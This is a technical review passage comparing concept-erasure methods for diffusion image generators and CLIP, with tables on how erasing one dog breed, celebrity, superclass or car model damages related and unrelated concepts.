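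In some failures, the generator drew the everyday meaning of the words in a name instead of the flower or bird. After the erasure of "blanket flower", a prompt for a "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man. Prompts for cliff swallows and tree swallows produced cliffs and trees. Thakral and colleagues saw this mainly with ESD and Receler. Apparently the edit had broken the link between the full name and the flower or bird, and left only the everyday meanings. Misleading names can't explain all of the loss, because "Gazania" has no everyday second meaning and its score still fell from 93.5% to 0% after ESD erased the Barbeton daisy.

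Thakral and colleagues also tested each method on ImageNet classes at various levels of similarity to the target, to find where it starts to fail. They scored similarity with the same image-based measure that is used to pick the neighbours. ESD and Forget-Me-Not deteriorated sharply at about 78% similarity, Receler at 80%, and SPM only beyond 90%. They read these levels off a plot and didn't define a cut-off for failure, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the ten breeds nearest to the Welsh springer all score at least 92%, which is above the level where each of the four methods began to fail.

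The 40 people in the user study judged the three nearest neighbours of each target. They recognised the right neighbour in 62% of SPM's images, 53% of Concept Ablation's, 38% of Forget-Me-Not's and 37% of ESD's. The published figure for Receler is 0.03%, which is probably a misprint for 3%. The whole study contained only 3,240 judgements, so a single "yes" for one method would have counted for more than 0.03%.

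The human and classifier results agree that SPM spares siblings best and Receler worst. They differ widely on Forget-Me-Not, where the classifier recognised siblings only 2% of the time. Perhaps its images kept a rough likeness that people could recognise but a classifier trained on clean examples could not.

### The other 93 breeds

Five neighbours are a small sample of dog breeds. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used 94 breeds in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the Bluetick, a type of hound, from another. They then generated 25 images of every breed and used a classifier to identify the breed in each image.

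The nine existing methods tested kept between 42% and 74% of the other breeds, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100%. The version of ESD that retrains the layers outside cross-attention did worst, keeping 42% after erasing the retriever. GLoCE, which uses small adapters that switch on only for the target, did best. But it still drew the retriever in 84% of images, so its high score is weak evidence of how much damage a successful erasure does. RECE removed both breeds completely and kept 61% of the others in one case and 73% in the other.

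The unedited model's score of exactly 100 is doubtful, because the classifier is 97.3% accurate and is unlikely to have named all 2,350 generated dogs correctly. SPM's results also suggest that some of its shortfall from 100 existed before the edit. SPM kept about 60% of the other breeds after erasing either target, and 58% after erasing ten breeds at once. Erasing ten times as many breeds should have increased the damage by more than that. SPM's images also matched their prompts as well as the unedited model's did, as measured by CLIP. However, GLoCE's 74% makes it unlikely that the unedited model scored as low as 60%.

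The comparison between methods doesn't depend on that baseline. MACE kept 43% and 46% of the other breeds, at least 15 points less than SPM on the same images with the same classifier. The harsher methods, at least, therefore damage siblings well beyond the nearest five.

### NetFive's impact matrix

Testing whether the damage is specific to siblings requires measuring unrelated concepts too, and NetFive's matrix of $\Delta$ values includes them. Each row of the matrix corresponds to one erased concept, which Bui and colleagues erased by fine-tuning the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

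In the row for "English springer", the target's detection rate falls to zero. The rates for the other four dogs all drop significantly, while those for the vehicles, buildings, instruments and equipment mostly stay the same. The pattern recurs down the matrix, where erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, "gun" or "nudity" has little effect on most of the 25 concepts. Bui and colleagues use the term **locality** to mean that an erasure strongly affects only the concepts close to the target.

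The main measure is the lenient top-five rule. Requiring the classifier's first guess to be right, or looking at its confidence, revealed weak effects on distant concepts too. Scores for related concepts still fell much further, often by more than 60 points.

Erasing concept A can also harm concept B more than erasing B harms A. The distance between two concepts is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot predict this asymmetry. The starting scores may be part of the reason. If the model draws A almost perfectly and B poorly, the same disturbance will probably show up more in B.

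The third finding is that **weakly learned concepts**, such as "oboe" and "bell cote", suffer whichever concept is erased. By the stricter first-guess measure, "oboe" lost at least 30 points in every row. When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two weak concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", and those were the two that always suffered. Because the affected concepts changed with the model, this is good evidence that the damage depends on how well a particular model has learned a concept.

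There are two ways to read this. Weakly learned concepts may really be more fragile. Or every erasure may disturb the whole model slightly, and only the weak concepts show it. Suppose that each image has some degree of recognisability, that these degrees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier detects the concept whenever the degree is above zero. If the curve's average is $m$, the detection rate is $G = \Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $m$. Now let an erasure lower $m$ by half a standard deviation for every concept:

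- A well-learned concept with $m = 2$ falls from 97.7% to 93.3%, a loss of about 4 points.
- A weakly learned concept with $m = 0.25$ falls from 59.9% to 40.1%, a loss of about 20 points.

The disturbance is the same in both cases, but in a matrix of detection rates the first would look like noise and the second like serious damage. The effects of erasure may therefore look cleanly local in NetFive partly because most of its concepts start with near-perfect scores.

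### SEE's keep set

Saha and colleagues found that erasure also damages concepts outside the neighbourhood. In SEE, the unedited model draws the requested object in about 92% of images from the keep set. After an erasure, the figure falls to 67% with UCE, 58% with RECE, and between 53% and 55% with MACE, AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM. Erasing a cup or a couch thus makes the model much worse at drawing giraffes and trains, with losses of 25 to 39 points. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were within about a point of these figures.

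In SEE, too, concepts closer to the erased one suffer more. When "cup" was erased, "wine glass" lost 44 points with UCE and between 46 and 50 with RECE, MACE and SPM. These losses were between 11 and 19 points larger than the average concept's under the same method. In NetFive, the damage fades to almost nothing within a few concepts of the target, but in SEE about a quarter or more of the images are lost across the whole keep set.

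### How local is the damage?

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) erased ten everyday classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They generated images from plain prompts such as "a photo of the cat" and classified them with CLIP. After erasure with UCE, CLIP classified about 98% of the images of the other nine classes correctly, almost the same as before.

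The next table compares the four studies that share methods. Its columns, from left to right, are from Thakral et al., Shi et al., Saha et al. and Sun et al. Each number is the percentage of concepts meant to be kept that the edited model still drew, averaged over the targets in that study.

| Method | Five nearest classes | 93 other dog breeds | Whole SEE keep set | Nine other everyday classes |
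|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| UCE | 45 | 53 | 67 | 98 |
| RECE | – | 67 | 58 | 98 |
| MACE | – | 44 | 55 | 97 |
| ESD (cross-attention version where specified) | 21 | 58 | 54 | 87 |
| SPM | 78 | 61 | 53 | – |

UCE's row fits the locality prediction that more concepts survive the further they are from the target. SPM's row shows the opposite pattern, with 78% of the five nearest classes kept in one study but only 53% of a wide range of objects kept in SEE. SPM left more of the target in place in the first study, but that isn't enough to explain the gap, since it kept 71% of the German shepherd's neighbours after erasing that breed almost completely. It would be very odd if erasing cups harmed giraffes more than erasing German shepherds harmed Rottweilers, so something in SEE's set-up probably adds to the losses.

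Nearly all of SEE's prompts attach adjectives to the object, and many describe things that few photographs show, such as a small red wooden giraffe. An edited model might still generate a giraffe from the prompt "giraffe" but fail on the longer prompt. Shared adjectives matter when the erased concept contains one. After erasing "blue couch", Saha and colleagues could no longer generate a blue chair with any of the methods, and after erasing "green broccoli", they could not generate a green handbag.

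Yet the paper's plots are evidence against adjectives as the main cause. When the target is a bare name such as "cup", each adjective in a prompt adds an attribute change from the target, and accuracy on the keep set rises with the number of changes. After erasure, the models therefore seem to draw prompts with many adjectives more accurately than plain ones. The models also struggled to draw a red clock after the erasure of "large bed", although "red clock" and "large bed" share no words.

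SEE's four judging models agreed, so the losses aren't one judge's mistake. NetFive's lenient top-five rule could hide mild damage, but probably not this much. In the bell-curve model above, a disturbance that lowers a concept from 92% to 67% would lower one that starts at 98% to about 86%. Bui and colleagues would have noticed a 12-point drop in every column.

The test by Sun and colleagues is lenient in another way. CLIP had only ten very different classes to choose from, so it would still label a badly distorted truck as a truck. Their 98% figure shows that the UCE-edited model still draws something truck-like, but it does not measure how well the model draws it.

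The settings are the most likely explanation for much of the gap, though nobody has tested this. The results for UCE, RECE and MACE in the last two columns come from the same base model, and eight of the ten everyday classes are also among SEE's objects, two of them under slightly different names, yet the results still differ by 30 to 40 points. UCE's effect depends heavily on which replacement the user picks and which concepts go on the preservation list. Saha and colleagues report using default settings for options such as image resolution, the number of denoising steps and the sampling method, but these don't determine the replacement or the preservation list.

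Settings can also distort a result in the other direction. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Concept Ablation kept 99% of the other classes, but only because it had erased so little that CLIP still detected the target in 98% of the images. In tests by Thakral and colleagues, the same method removed the target from 63% of images.

Some erasure methods damage unrelated classes more than others, even with plain prompts. Thakral and colleagues ran a second experiment on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with little in common, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball. They erased each class in turn and averaged the accuracy on the others. The unedited model scored about 88%. SPM's models scored 82% and Concept Ablation's 85%, but ESD's only 66%. In the table above, ESD is also the only method that clearly harmed the nine everyday classes.

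ESD damages other concepts at any distance from the erased one, though the damage falls steeply with distance. When it erased the English springer, the unrelated Imagenette classes lost about 18 points, whereas the neighbours of the Welsh springer lost 75.

Consistent with locality, erasure does the most damage to concepts close to the erased one, but only some methods leave distant concepts intact. The average losses in SEE are probably too high to apply to ordinary prompts, given how well the same methods did elsewhere. A small experiment could settle this by prompting SEE's edited models with the 79 bare object names and scoring the images with both SEE's judges and NetFive's.

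### Erasing several concepts at once

All of these experiments erased only one concept from each copy of the model. In practice, erasure requests accumulate, and the damage spreads further when several concepts are erased from the same model. Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten Imagenette classes together and tested the other five, which the unedited model drew in 98% of images by the top-five measure. That share fell to 73% with MACE, 67% with Concept Ablation, 56% with ESD and 50% with UCE. These are large losses for classes as different as churches and golf balls.

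They then erased all 25 NetFive concepts together and tested 75 others, 25 related to the erased concepts and 50 unrelated. With ESD, the related concepts lost an average of 36 points and the unrelated ones 19. Organs, pianos, guitars, drums and cellos, the relatives of the five erased wind instruments, fell from 99% to 33%. The relatives of the erased dogs fell only from 100% to 94%, perhaps because just two of these five relatives were dog breeds and the others were a fox, a wolf and a hyena. After erasure with UCE, the model could draw almost none of the 75 kept concepts.

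The effect is even stronger within a single family. When Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds at once, MACE kept 1.5% of the remaining breeds, UCE 10%, RECE 20% and the cross-attention version of ESD 36%. When they erased only one breed, the four methods kept between 43% and 73%.

Famous people are siblings too, if "person" counts as the parent, and they seem easier to keep apart. Sun and colleagues erased 10 celebrities and then 100, and tested a separate group of 100 whom the unedited model drew recognisably in 97.5% of images:

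| Method | Others kept after erasing 10 celebrities (%) | Others kept after erasing 100 celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 96.7 | 91.6 |
| UCE | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 87.3 | 11.1 |
| RECE | 80.0 | 21.8 |
| ESD | 34.9 | 24.2 |

Erasing ten dog breeds with MACE also removed nearly every other breed, but erasing a hundred celebrities removed hardly any others. Faces may be easier to separate than breeds, since each name belongs to one person. Sun and colleagues also included the 100 kept celebrities as a retain set, which probably helped. If the older methods also received that list, the celebrity results are for protected siblings and aren't comparable with UCE's results for unprotected spaniels.

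ESD has no such list, and it lost almost two-thirds of the other celebrities after only ten erasures. UCE removed the targets well when there were ten, but after a hundred erasures it drew the people it was meant to erase in 59% of images. Its 77% for the other celebrities is therefore partly due to erasing less.

### Newer generators

Nearly all of these numbers come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the repeats used versions 1.5 and 2.1, which are similar in design. But when Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes with ESD, the other five kept 75% on version 2.1, compared with 56% on version 1.4.

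FLUX.1 dev is a better test of whether the problem carries over to other architectures, because it uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and has no separate cross-attention layers to edit. Sun and colleagues instead edited layers that process the text embeddings. In their example images, a model with Mickey Mouse erased still drew Pikachu and Snoopy, and one with Van Gogh erased still imitated Monet and Picasso. All of these images come from their own method, and a few selected examples can't show how often sibling concepts survive.

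On FLUX, they erased nudity and compared images for ordinary captions before and after the edit, using a standard distance between sets of images that is zero when the two sets match. ESD scored 55, UCE 30 and their own method 26. ESD changed unrelated images the most, as it had on Stable Diffusion, but the comparison includes no scores for sibling concepts.

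## Effects on parent and child concepts in image generators

Erasing a broad concept leaves most of its child concepts intact, so a model with "food" erased can still draw a pizza. Very few studies have measured how erasing a concept affects its parent concepts.

### Erasing a broad class

Saha and colleagues erased each of SEE's 11 superclasses, such as "vehicle", and then prompted the edited models for its members, both plainly ("an image of a car") and with adjectives ("an image of a red car"). They used CLIP to classify each picture as one of the 11 superclasses. If erasing "vehicle" worked, few of these pictures would be classified as vehicles. The table gives the percentage still classified as the erased superclass, with the range across six erasure methods.

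| Erased superclass | Unedited model | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96 | 92–95 |
| Furniture | 97 | 89–97 |
| Animal | 93 | 90–95 |
| Outdoor | 91 | 89–93 |
| Food | 94 | 88–94 |
| Appliance | 91 | 88–91 |
| Sports | 88 | 81–85 |
| Electronic | 86 | 79–81 |
| Accessory | 92 | 75–82 |
| Kitchen | 95 | 59–66 |
| Indoor | 86 | 57–62 |

Saha and colleagues summarise this as 80–100% for eight superclasses and 57–80% for the other three. Their table shows a slightly different split, with seven superclasses above 80% for every method, two around 80%, and only "kitchen" and "indoor" well below.

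In the published examples, prompting with the name of an erased superclass no longer produced that concept. The prompt "food" did not produce food, but "a large pizza" produced a pizza with every erasure method. Models with "vehicle" erased still generated bicycles, and models with "animal" erased still generated dogs.

The targets "kitchen", "indoor" and "outdoor" name places rather than kinds of things, so it is hardly a failure if a model still generates fire hydrants after "outdoor" is erased. But "vehicle", "furniture", "animal" and "food" do name kinds of things, and their members still appeared in at least 88% of images.

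Averaged over the 11 superclasses, the rate fell from 92% to between 81% and 84%. When the target was a single object, the same methods lost 25 to 39 points on objects that should have been preserved. The two tests aren't equally strict, since a giraffe prompt has to produce a giraffe to count as preserved, while any animal counts as a failure to erase "animal". Still, erasing the word "animal" does very little to stop a model from generating animals.

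The methods erase a child concept more effectively when its name contains the target's name. After an object such as "bird" was erased, the detection rate for that object and its 63 variants with adjectives averaged between 23% (RECE) and 34% (SPM), compared with 93% before. Variants further from the bare name still appeared more often. In one example, every method suppressed "a bird", but the generators still drew a red bird. Results also varied a lot by object. For "car", "couch" and "teddy bear", the rate was still 68% to 73% after RECE and 81% to 86% after SPM.

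The word "pizza" doesn't contain "food", and people presumably caption photographs of pizza as "pizza". The model may therefore have learned to draw pizzas while relying little on "food", the word that the edit changed.

Some methods have a similar weakness when they erase groups of fictional characters. Liu and colleagues erased whole series and counted an image as a failure if CLIP found at least one of the series' characters in it. With SPM, the failure rate was 43% for small series, 53% for medium ones and 68% for large ones. Part of that rise may be because a larger series has more characters for CLIP to find. MACE failed in only 5% to 12% of images, but it preserved other series in only 7% to 19%, compared with 52% to 73% for the unedited model.

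### Too far sideways, not far enough down

Erasing a concept can damage its siblings but spare its children. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of erasing "cat" with existing methods, which can make the model worse at generating dogs while leaving it able to generate Siamese cats.

Erasing "cat" can harm dogs yet leave Siamese cats intact because a typical erasure objective has no information that a Siamese cat is a cat and a dog isn't. How far the change spreads therefore depends on how the model represents each name, and CLIP's text encoder does not group names by category. Xue and colleagues found that "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to "cat" and 0.89 to "pig", but only 0.86 to "service dog" and 0.85 to "guide dog". An edit that spread evenly outwards from "dog" would reach cats and pigs before guide dogs.

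To measure both faults together, Xue and colleagues took 20 objects and had ChatGPT list 15 terms that should disappear with each one and 15 nearby concepts that should stay. For "horse", the first list includes "mare", "pony" and "war horse", and the second includes "zebra", "donkey" and "giraffe". The first list mixes synonyms with children, so it isn't a pure test of children. A vision-language model then judged whether each picture showed the concept. These are the percentages of "yes" answers, using the five terms from each list that Xue and colleagues held back for testing:

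| Method | Target (should be low) | Terms that should go (should be low) | Neighbours (should be high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83 | 92 | 81 |
| ESD-x | 3 | 40 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4 | 50 | 26 |
| SPM | 36 | 33 | 15 |
| MACE | 2 | 9 | 69 |
| UCE | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Receler | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| CRCE | 1 | 26 | 80 |

Forget-Me-Not fails most clearly on both counts, leaving half of the terms it should have erased and losing more than two-thirds of the neighbouring concepts. ESD-x has the same problem to a lesser degree.

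UCE and Receler seem to erase the child concepts, but they remove nearly everything else too. Xue and colleagues report that prompts given to Receler produced plain colours. If "pony" and "zebra" both give a blank picture, the low score for "pony" is no evidence that the edit was specific to horses. Among the older methods, MACE comes closest to erasing only the target and its children, although some of its scenes degraded into texture.

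CRCE, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, trains on both lists, erasing the concepts on one and preserving those on the other. Naming child concepts on the erasure list helps, since terms that CRCE had trained on survived in 13% of images and unseen terms in 26%. But a longer list can also remove concepts that should remain. In one case, erasing the Joker together with the description "Gotham City antagonist" left the model unable to draw Batman.

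### Erasing the children one at a time

Each object in SEE has a fixed number of children, or variants, so Saha and colleagues could list them all. They compared erasing only an object's name, erasing all its variants in a single edit, and erasing the variants one after another. The last method worked best. After a single edit that covered all 63 variants of "teddy bear", the models still drew bear-like objects, but after successive edits, none of them drew a teddy bear. "Couch" was harder to erase, and RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects after successive edits.

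A likely reason is that each new edit starts from the model the last one produced, so it can remove whatever remains of the target. A single edit has to find one change to the weights that works for every prompt. Successive edits may also change the weights more. Saha and colleagues plotted only how often the target still appeared, so the damage to other concepts is unknown. It could be large, given how few other breeds survived when Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds together.

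The approach also requires a complete list of the phrases that might produce a concept. The list is short for SEE's adjectives, but nobody could write down every phrase that might produce an animal.

### Using a taxonomy to find the children

WordNet already lists many of a concept's children. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called HGSS, which edits the embeddings of each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the concept to be erased is "mammal" and a user types "a poodle running in the park", HGSS searches WordNet, finds that a poodle is a kind of mammal, and subtracts the "poodle" direction from the prompt's embeddings.

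When looking up related concepts in WordNet, HGSS ignores very general ancestors such as "object" and "entity", because they would make "car" and "apple" count as related. It also checks compound nouns as a whole, so that erasing "mammal" does not also erase "baseball bat" because "bat" can mean the animal. For words that WordNet lacks, such as brand names, HGSS uses CLIP similarity instead.

With HGSS, members of the erased class still appeared in 10.0% of cases on SEE's superclass test, compared with 81% to 84% for the methods that edit weights. Most of that gap comes from Semantic Surgery, the earlier method HGSS builds on, which picks the words to suppress by CLIP similarity and had already reached 29.5% without the taxonomy. Adding only the taxonomy lookup lowered the rate to 12.2%. For animals, the full method cut the rate from 34% to under 2%. The highest remaining rates were for "kitchen"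 (19%) and "indoor" (25%), which contain many compound nouns that the cautious compound rule leaves alone.

Extending erasure further down the hierarchy with the lookup alone also reduced accuracy on the concepts to keep from 31% to 21%. HGSS's second component, which keeps surviving adjectives attached to their nouns during the early denoising steps, brought accuracy back to 30%. The weight-editing methods scored much higher, at 53% to 67%, but Dai and colleagues built their keep set differently and warn against the comparison. On UnlearnCanvas, a separate benchmark of styles and objects, HGSS kept about 95% of the other objects, compared with 98% for Semantic Surgery.

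### What happens to the parent

Dai and colleagues also point out that when the target is a child concept such as "rose", the parent prompt "flower" may still produce a rose. Suppressing "flower" to prevent this would damage the other flowers.

Very few experiments measure how erasing a concept affects prompts for its parent. The large sibling tests used prompts that named specific breeds. EraseBench also tests mostly siblings, but it includes "weapon" as the parent of "gun". In their main results, however, Amara and colleagues combine this pair with other sensitive concepts into one score for each type of relation, so the effect on "weapon" can't be separated out.

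The most direct evidence comes from *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shows that Stable Diffusion gets visibly worse at the plain prompt "person" as more celebrities are erased. The paper attributes this to each erasure suppressing some features specific to one celebrity and some that any picture of a person needs, with the loss of these shared features accumulating.

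Tu and colleagues designed a method to protect the parent concept. On a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, parent concepts scored 26.21 with the full method and 24.99 with its components removed. This is evidence that the protection helps a little, but both scores come from edited models, so they don't measure how much the editing harmed the parent concepts.

Damage to "person" does not seem inevitable either. After MACE erased 100 celebrities in the tests by Sun and colleagues, the model still drew most other celebrities recognisably, so it could almost certainly still draw people. In any case, erasing many celebrities is a much larger intervention than erasing one breed.

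### The Snoopy test

One widely reused test includes the prompt "dog". In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked five other concepts: Mickey, Spongebob, Pikachu, "dog" and "legislator". They generated ten images per concept for each of 80 prompt templates, both before and after the edit.

They compared the two sets with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the average and the spread of those vectors:

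$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_0 - \mu_1\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1 - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma_1)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the features before the edit, and $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are those after it. The score is zero when the two sets are identical.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, AdaVD, changes the cross-attention values during generation and leaves the weights alone. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, repeated the test with CARE, a variant of AdaVD, and copied the scores of the other methods from the earlier paper. Here are the FID scores for three of the kept concepts:

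| Method | Mickey | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 4.43 | 1.95 | 5.32 |
| AdaVD | 5.72 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
| SPM | 33.06 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
| Concept Ablation | 38.44 | 27.76 | 27.36 |
| MACE | 118.01 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| Negative prompting | 59.58 | 67.51 | 55.22 |

Negative prompting leaves the weights alone and steers each image away from an unwanted word.

FID scores can reasonably be compared within a column. Pictures of dogs, for example, changed far more under MACE than under AdaVD. Comparing scores across a row is misleading because FID depends on how varied the pictures for a prompt are to begin with, so the same degree of disturbance can produce different scores for different prompts. AdaVD's score for "legislator" is more than twice its score for "dog", but this doesn't show that erasing Snoopy disturbs pictures of legislators more than pictures of dogs. A fair comparison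 would need a baseline for each prompt, such as the distance between two batches generated by the unedited model from different random noise.

The variety of the prompts can't explain every result in the table, though. With the same prompts, negative prompting changed images of dogs more than images of legislators, while AdaVD changed legislators more. Perhaps steering every image away from Snoopy also steers it away from dogs, but a single test is weak evidence for that.

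A low FID for "dog" after the erasure of Snoopy is weak evidence of how erasing a real breed, such as the spaniel, would affect the parent concept. Snoopy is nominally a beagle, but he looks like a cartoon character and is probably closer to Mickey than to any real dog. The prompt "a dog" presumably almost never produces Snoopy, so even a perfect erasure would leave its images practically unchanged. A common breed makes up a real share of the images the model produces for that prompt.

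### Worse dogs or fewer breeds

Erasing a dog breed could harm the parent concept, "dog", in two ways. The model might draw dogs badly, with distorted legs or smeared faces, or it might draw them well but from a narrower range of breeds.

If a model drew ten breeds equally often for the prompt "a dog", a perfect erasure of the Welsh springer spaniel would leave nine. Erasing that breed with ESD also stopped the model from drawing the Brittany spaniel, the English springer and the English setter when prompted by name. If those breeds also disappeared from the "dog" pictures, only six would remain. A classifier that checks only for a dog would give the original model and both erased versions perfect scores. FID might rise, but it would not show whether the cause was bad anatomy or missing breeds.

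It's also possible that the range of dogs generated would barely change. If an edit mainly breaks the link between a breed's name and its appearance, the plain prompt "a dog" could still produce the erased breed. This would preserve the parent concept's variety, but it would not give whoever asked for the erasure what they wanted.

A breed classifier could settle this by counting the breeds in a batch of "dog" pictures before and after the edit, while a separate score tracked image quality. Nobody seems to have published such a count for an erased breed. The batch would have to be fairly large, because a breed that makes up 5% of the pictures would be missing from a batch of ten about 60% of the time by chance. It takes about 60 pictures to bring that chance below 5%.

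## Damage to related classes in CLIP

Making CLIP forget a few dog breeds usually lowers its accuracy on other breeds too, and the most aggressive methods reduce it to about chance on all of them. Its accuracy on cars, food and flowers changes much less. Erasure in image generators also does the most damage to concepts near the target, but generators fail differently from a model that labels images.

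### Every photograph still gets a label

After a breed is erased from an image generator, the model can produce a generic dog, an unrelated object or a patch of plain colour instead. When CLIP is used as a classifier, it always picks a label from the user's list. If it no longer recognises golden retrievers, it will most likely label photographs of them as a similar breed, such as the flat-coated retriever.

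These stray photographs don't lower the sibling's accuracy. Suppose a test has 50 photographs of each breed, and CLIP labels 40 of the flat-coated retrievers correctly. If it now also labels all 50 golden retrievers as flat-coated, accuracy for the flat-coated retriever is still 80%, because that score counts only photographs of flat-coated retrievers. But the label is correct for only 40 of the 90 photographs that receive it, or 44%. Anyone using CLIP to search a photo collection would notice these errors, but the accuracy scores in the experiments below don't measure them.

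If a user deletes "golden retriever" from CLIP's list of candidate labels, CLIP can no longer give that answer, and its accuracy on sibling breeds can't fall, because a correct label that scored highest before the deletion still scores highest after it. This isn't unlearning, since the model's knowledge stays intact. But it shows that when unlearning does lower sibling accuracy, the cause is the change to the weights, not the loss of a possible answer.

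### Forgetting ten of 99 dog breeds

Tan and Gong ran their case study on ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They took 99 dog breeds from ImageNet and used WordNet to sort them into 14 parent classes, such as "retriever" and "setter". Then they chose ten breeds that CLIP recognised well, including the Labrador, the golden retriever, the German shepherd and the Samoyed, and fine-tuned the model on 200 photographs of each. They used no photographs of the other 89 breeds for fine-tuning.

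They compared nine methods:

- **Gradient ascent** raises the model's error on the target photographs without limit.
- **Gradient difference** does the same, but also trains the model to give those photographs their parent labels.
- **Gradient ascent with penalties** discourages changes to the model's probabilities for the parents and the other breeds.
- **Relabelling** trains on random wrong labels, and **SalUn** does so only in the weights that matter most for the target.
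- **Maximum entropy** pushes the model towards giving every breed the same probability, and also trains on parent labels.
- **Task vector** trains a copy of the model to be better at the target, then subtracts that change from the original weights.
- **NPO** (negative preference optimisation) is a bounded relative of gradient ascent, used here with the same penalties.
- **The hinge method**, Tan and Gong's own, has the same penalties and stops once another label wins.

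The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column of numbers should be low and the others high.

| Method | Forgotten breeds | Other breeds | Parents of forgotten breeds | Parents of other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 93.4 | 65.6 | 86.2 | 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 9.3 | 69.6 | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent with penalties | 3.0 | 36.0 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
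| Relabelling | 43.8 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| SalUn | 34.8 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 30.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 53.2 | 46.8 | 95.2 | 45.1 |
| Task vector | 36.6 | 62.4 | 79.6 | 44.6 |
| NPO | 8.0 | 53.9 | 88.0 | 49.3 |
| Hinge method | 2.0 | 54.6 | 88.2 | 48.2 |

Plain gradient ascent and gradient difference erased the ten breeds completely, and they also did the most harm to the other 89. After plain gradient ascent, CLIP's accuracy was close to chance, which is 1% among the 99 breeds and 7% among the 14 parent classes.

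With gradient difference, protecting the parent class did not protect its siblings. The method trained CLIP on parent labels, so CLIP could still identify most photographs of a forgotten breed as a retriever or a terrier, but it recognised only 9% of the other breeds.

Adding the penalties to gradient ascent raised accuracy on the other breeds from 1.6% to 36.0%. Replacing the unlimited loss with the hinge, which acts as a stopping rule, raised it to 54.6% with about the same degree of forgetting. This was still 11 points lower than before erasure.

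Tan and Gong's summary score, "utility", makes the loss of accuracy on sibling breeds look smaller. It averages the share of accuracy kept on the sibling breeds, on the parents of those breeds and on the parents of the forgotten breeds. For the hinge method these shares are 83%, 95% and 100%, which average 93%. Because two of the three shares are for parent classes, a method can score well while losing a sixth of its accuracy on sibling breeds.

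"Parent" here means a group of breeds, so the parent scores don't measure whether CLIP still recognises a golden retriever as a dog. The highest parent score, 95.2% for maximum entropy, is above the unedited model's, probably because the method trained on those same labels. Scores for the parents of the other breeds, which were not part of that training, fell by almost six points.

### Siblings, cousins and well-known breeds

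The "other breeds" column mixes siblings of the forgotten breeds with more distant relatives, so we can't tell from it whether the flat-coated retriever lost more than a poodle did. A second experiment gives a hint. In it, Tan and Gong made CLIP forget whole groups, such as the retrievers, together with every breed in them, so the remaining breeds were all more distant relatives of the forgotten ones.

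The remaining breeds lost less accuracy than in the first experiment. After gradient ascent, accuracy on them was 29.1%, compared with 1.6% before. It fell by 7 points instead of 11 with the hinge method, and by 4 instead of 12 with NPO. These smaller losses would be expected if erasure mostly damages siblings. But CLIP also recognised these targets less well to begin with (80.3%, compared with 93.4%), and less familiar targets may need a smaller edit.

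Forgetting a group completely was also harder with some methods. After NPO, CLIP gave the correct group for only 8% of the photographs but the correct breed for 25%. Similarly, the generators that could no longer draw "food" still drew pizza, though far fewer child concepts survived in CLIP because the request covered the breeds as well as the group.

Tan and Gong tested the effect of familiarity by choosing three sets of breeds that CLIP recognised 93%, 83% and 76% of the time. When the hinge method was used to forget each set, accuracy on the other breeds fell by 11.0, 8.5 and 4.3 points respectively. This fits a loss that stops once another label outscores the correct one, because a less familiar breed starts with a smaller lead. NPO's results fall in the same order, but those of gradient difference and the task vector don't. The pattern may hold only for methods with a bounded loss.

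### Car models

The second dataset contains 292 car models with 48 parent classes, which appear to be makes such as Audi. Tan and Gong had kept only car models that CLIP recognised at least 20% of the time. They made CLIP forget nine of these models, including the Audi A7, the Jaguar XK and the Corvette. The table shows results for a selection of the methods, again in per cent.

| Method | Forgotten models | Other models | Parents of forgotten models | Parents of other models |
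|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 92.1 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8 | 18.6 | 88.7 | 69.8 |
| Gradient ascent with penalties | 1.4 | 8.2 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Task vector | 28.5 | 60.9 | 82.8 | 68.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 39.8 | 89.7 | 70.1 |
| Hinge method | 2.4 | 59.0 | 88.0 | 68.7 |

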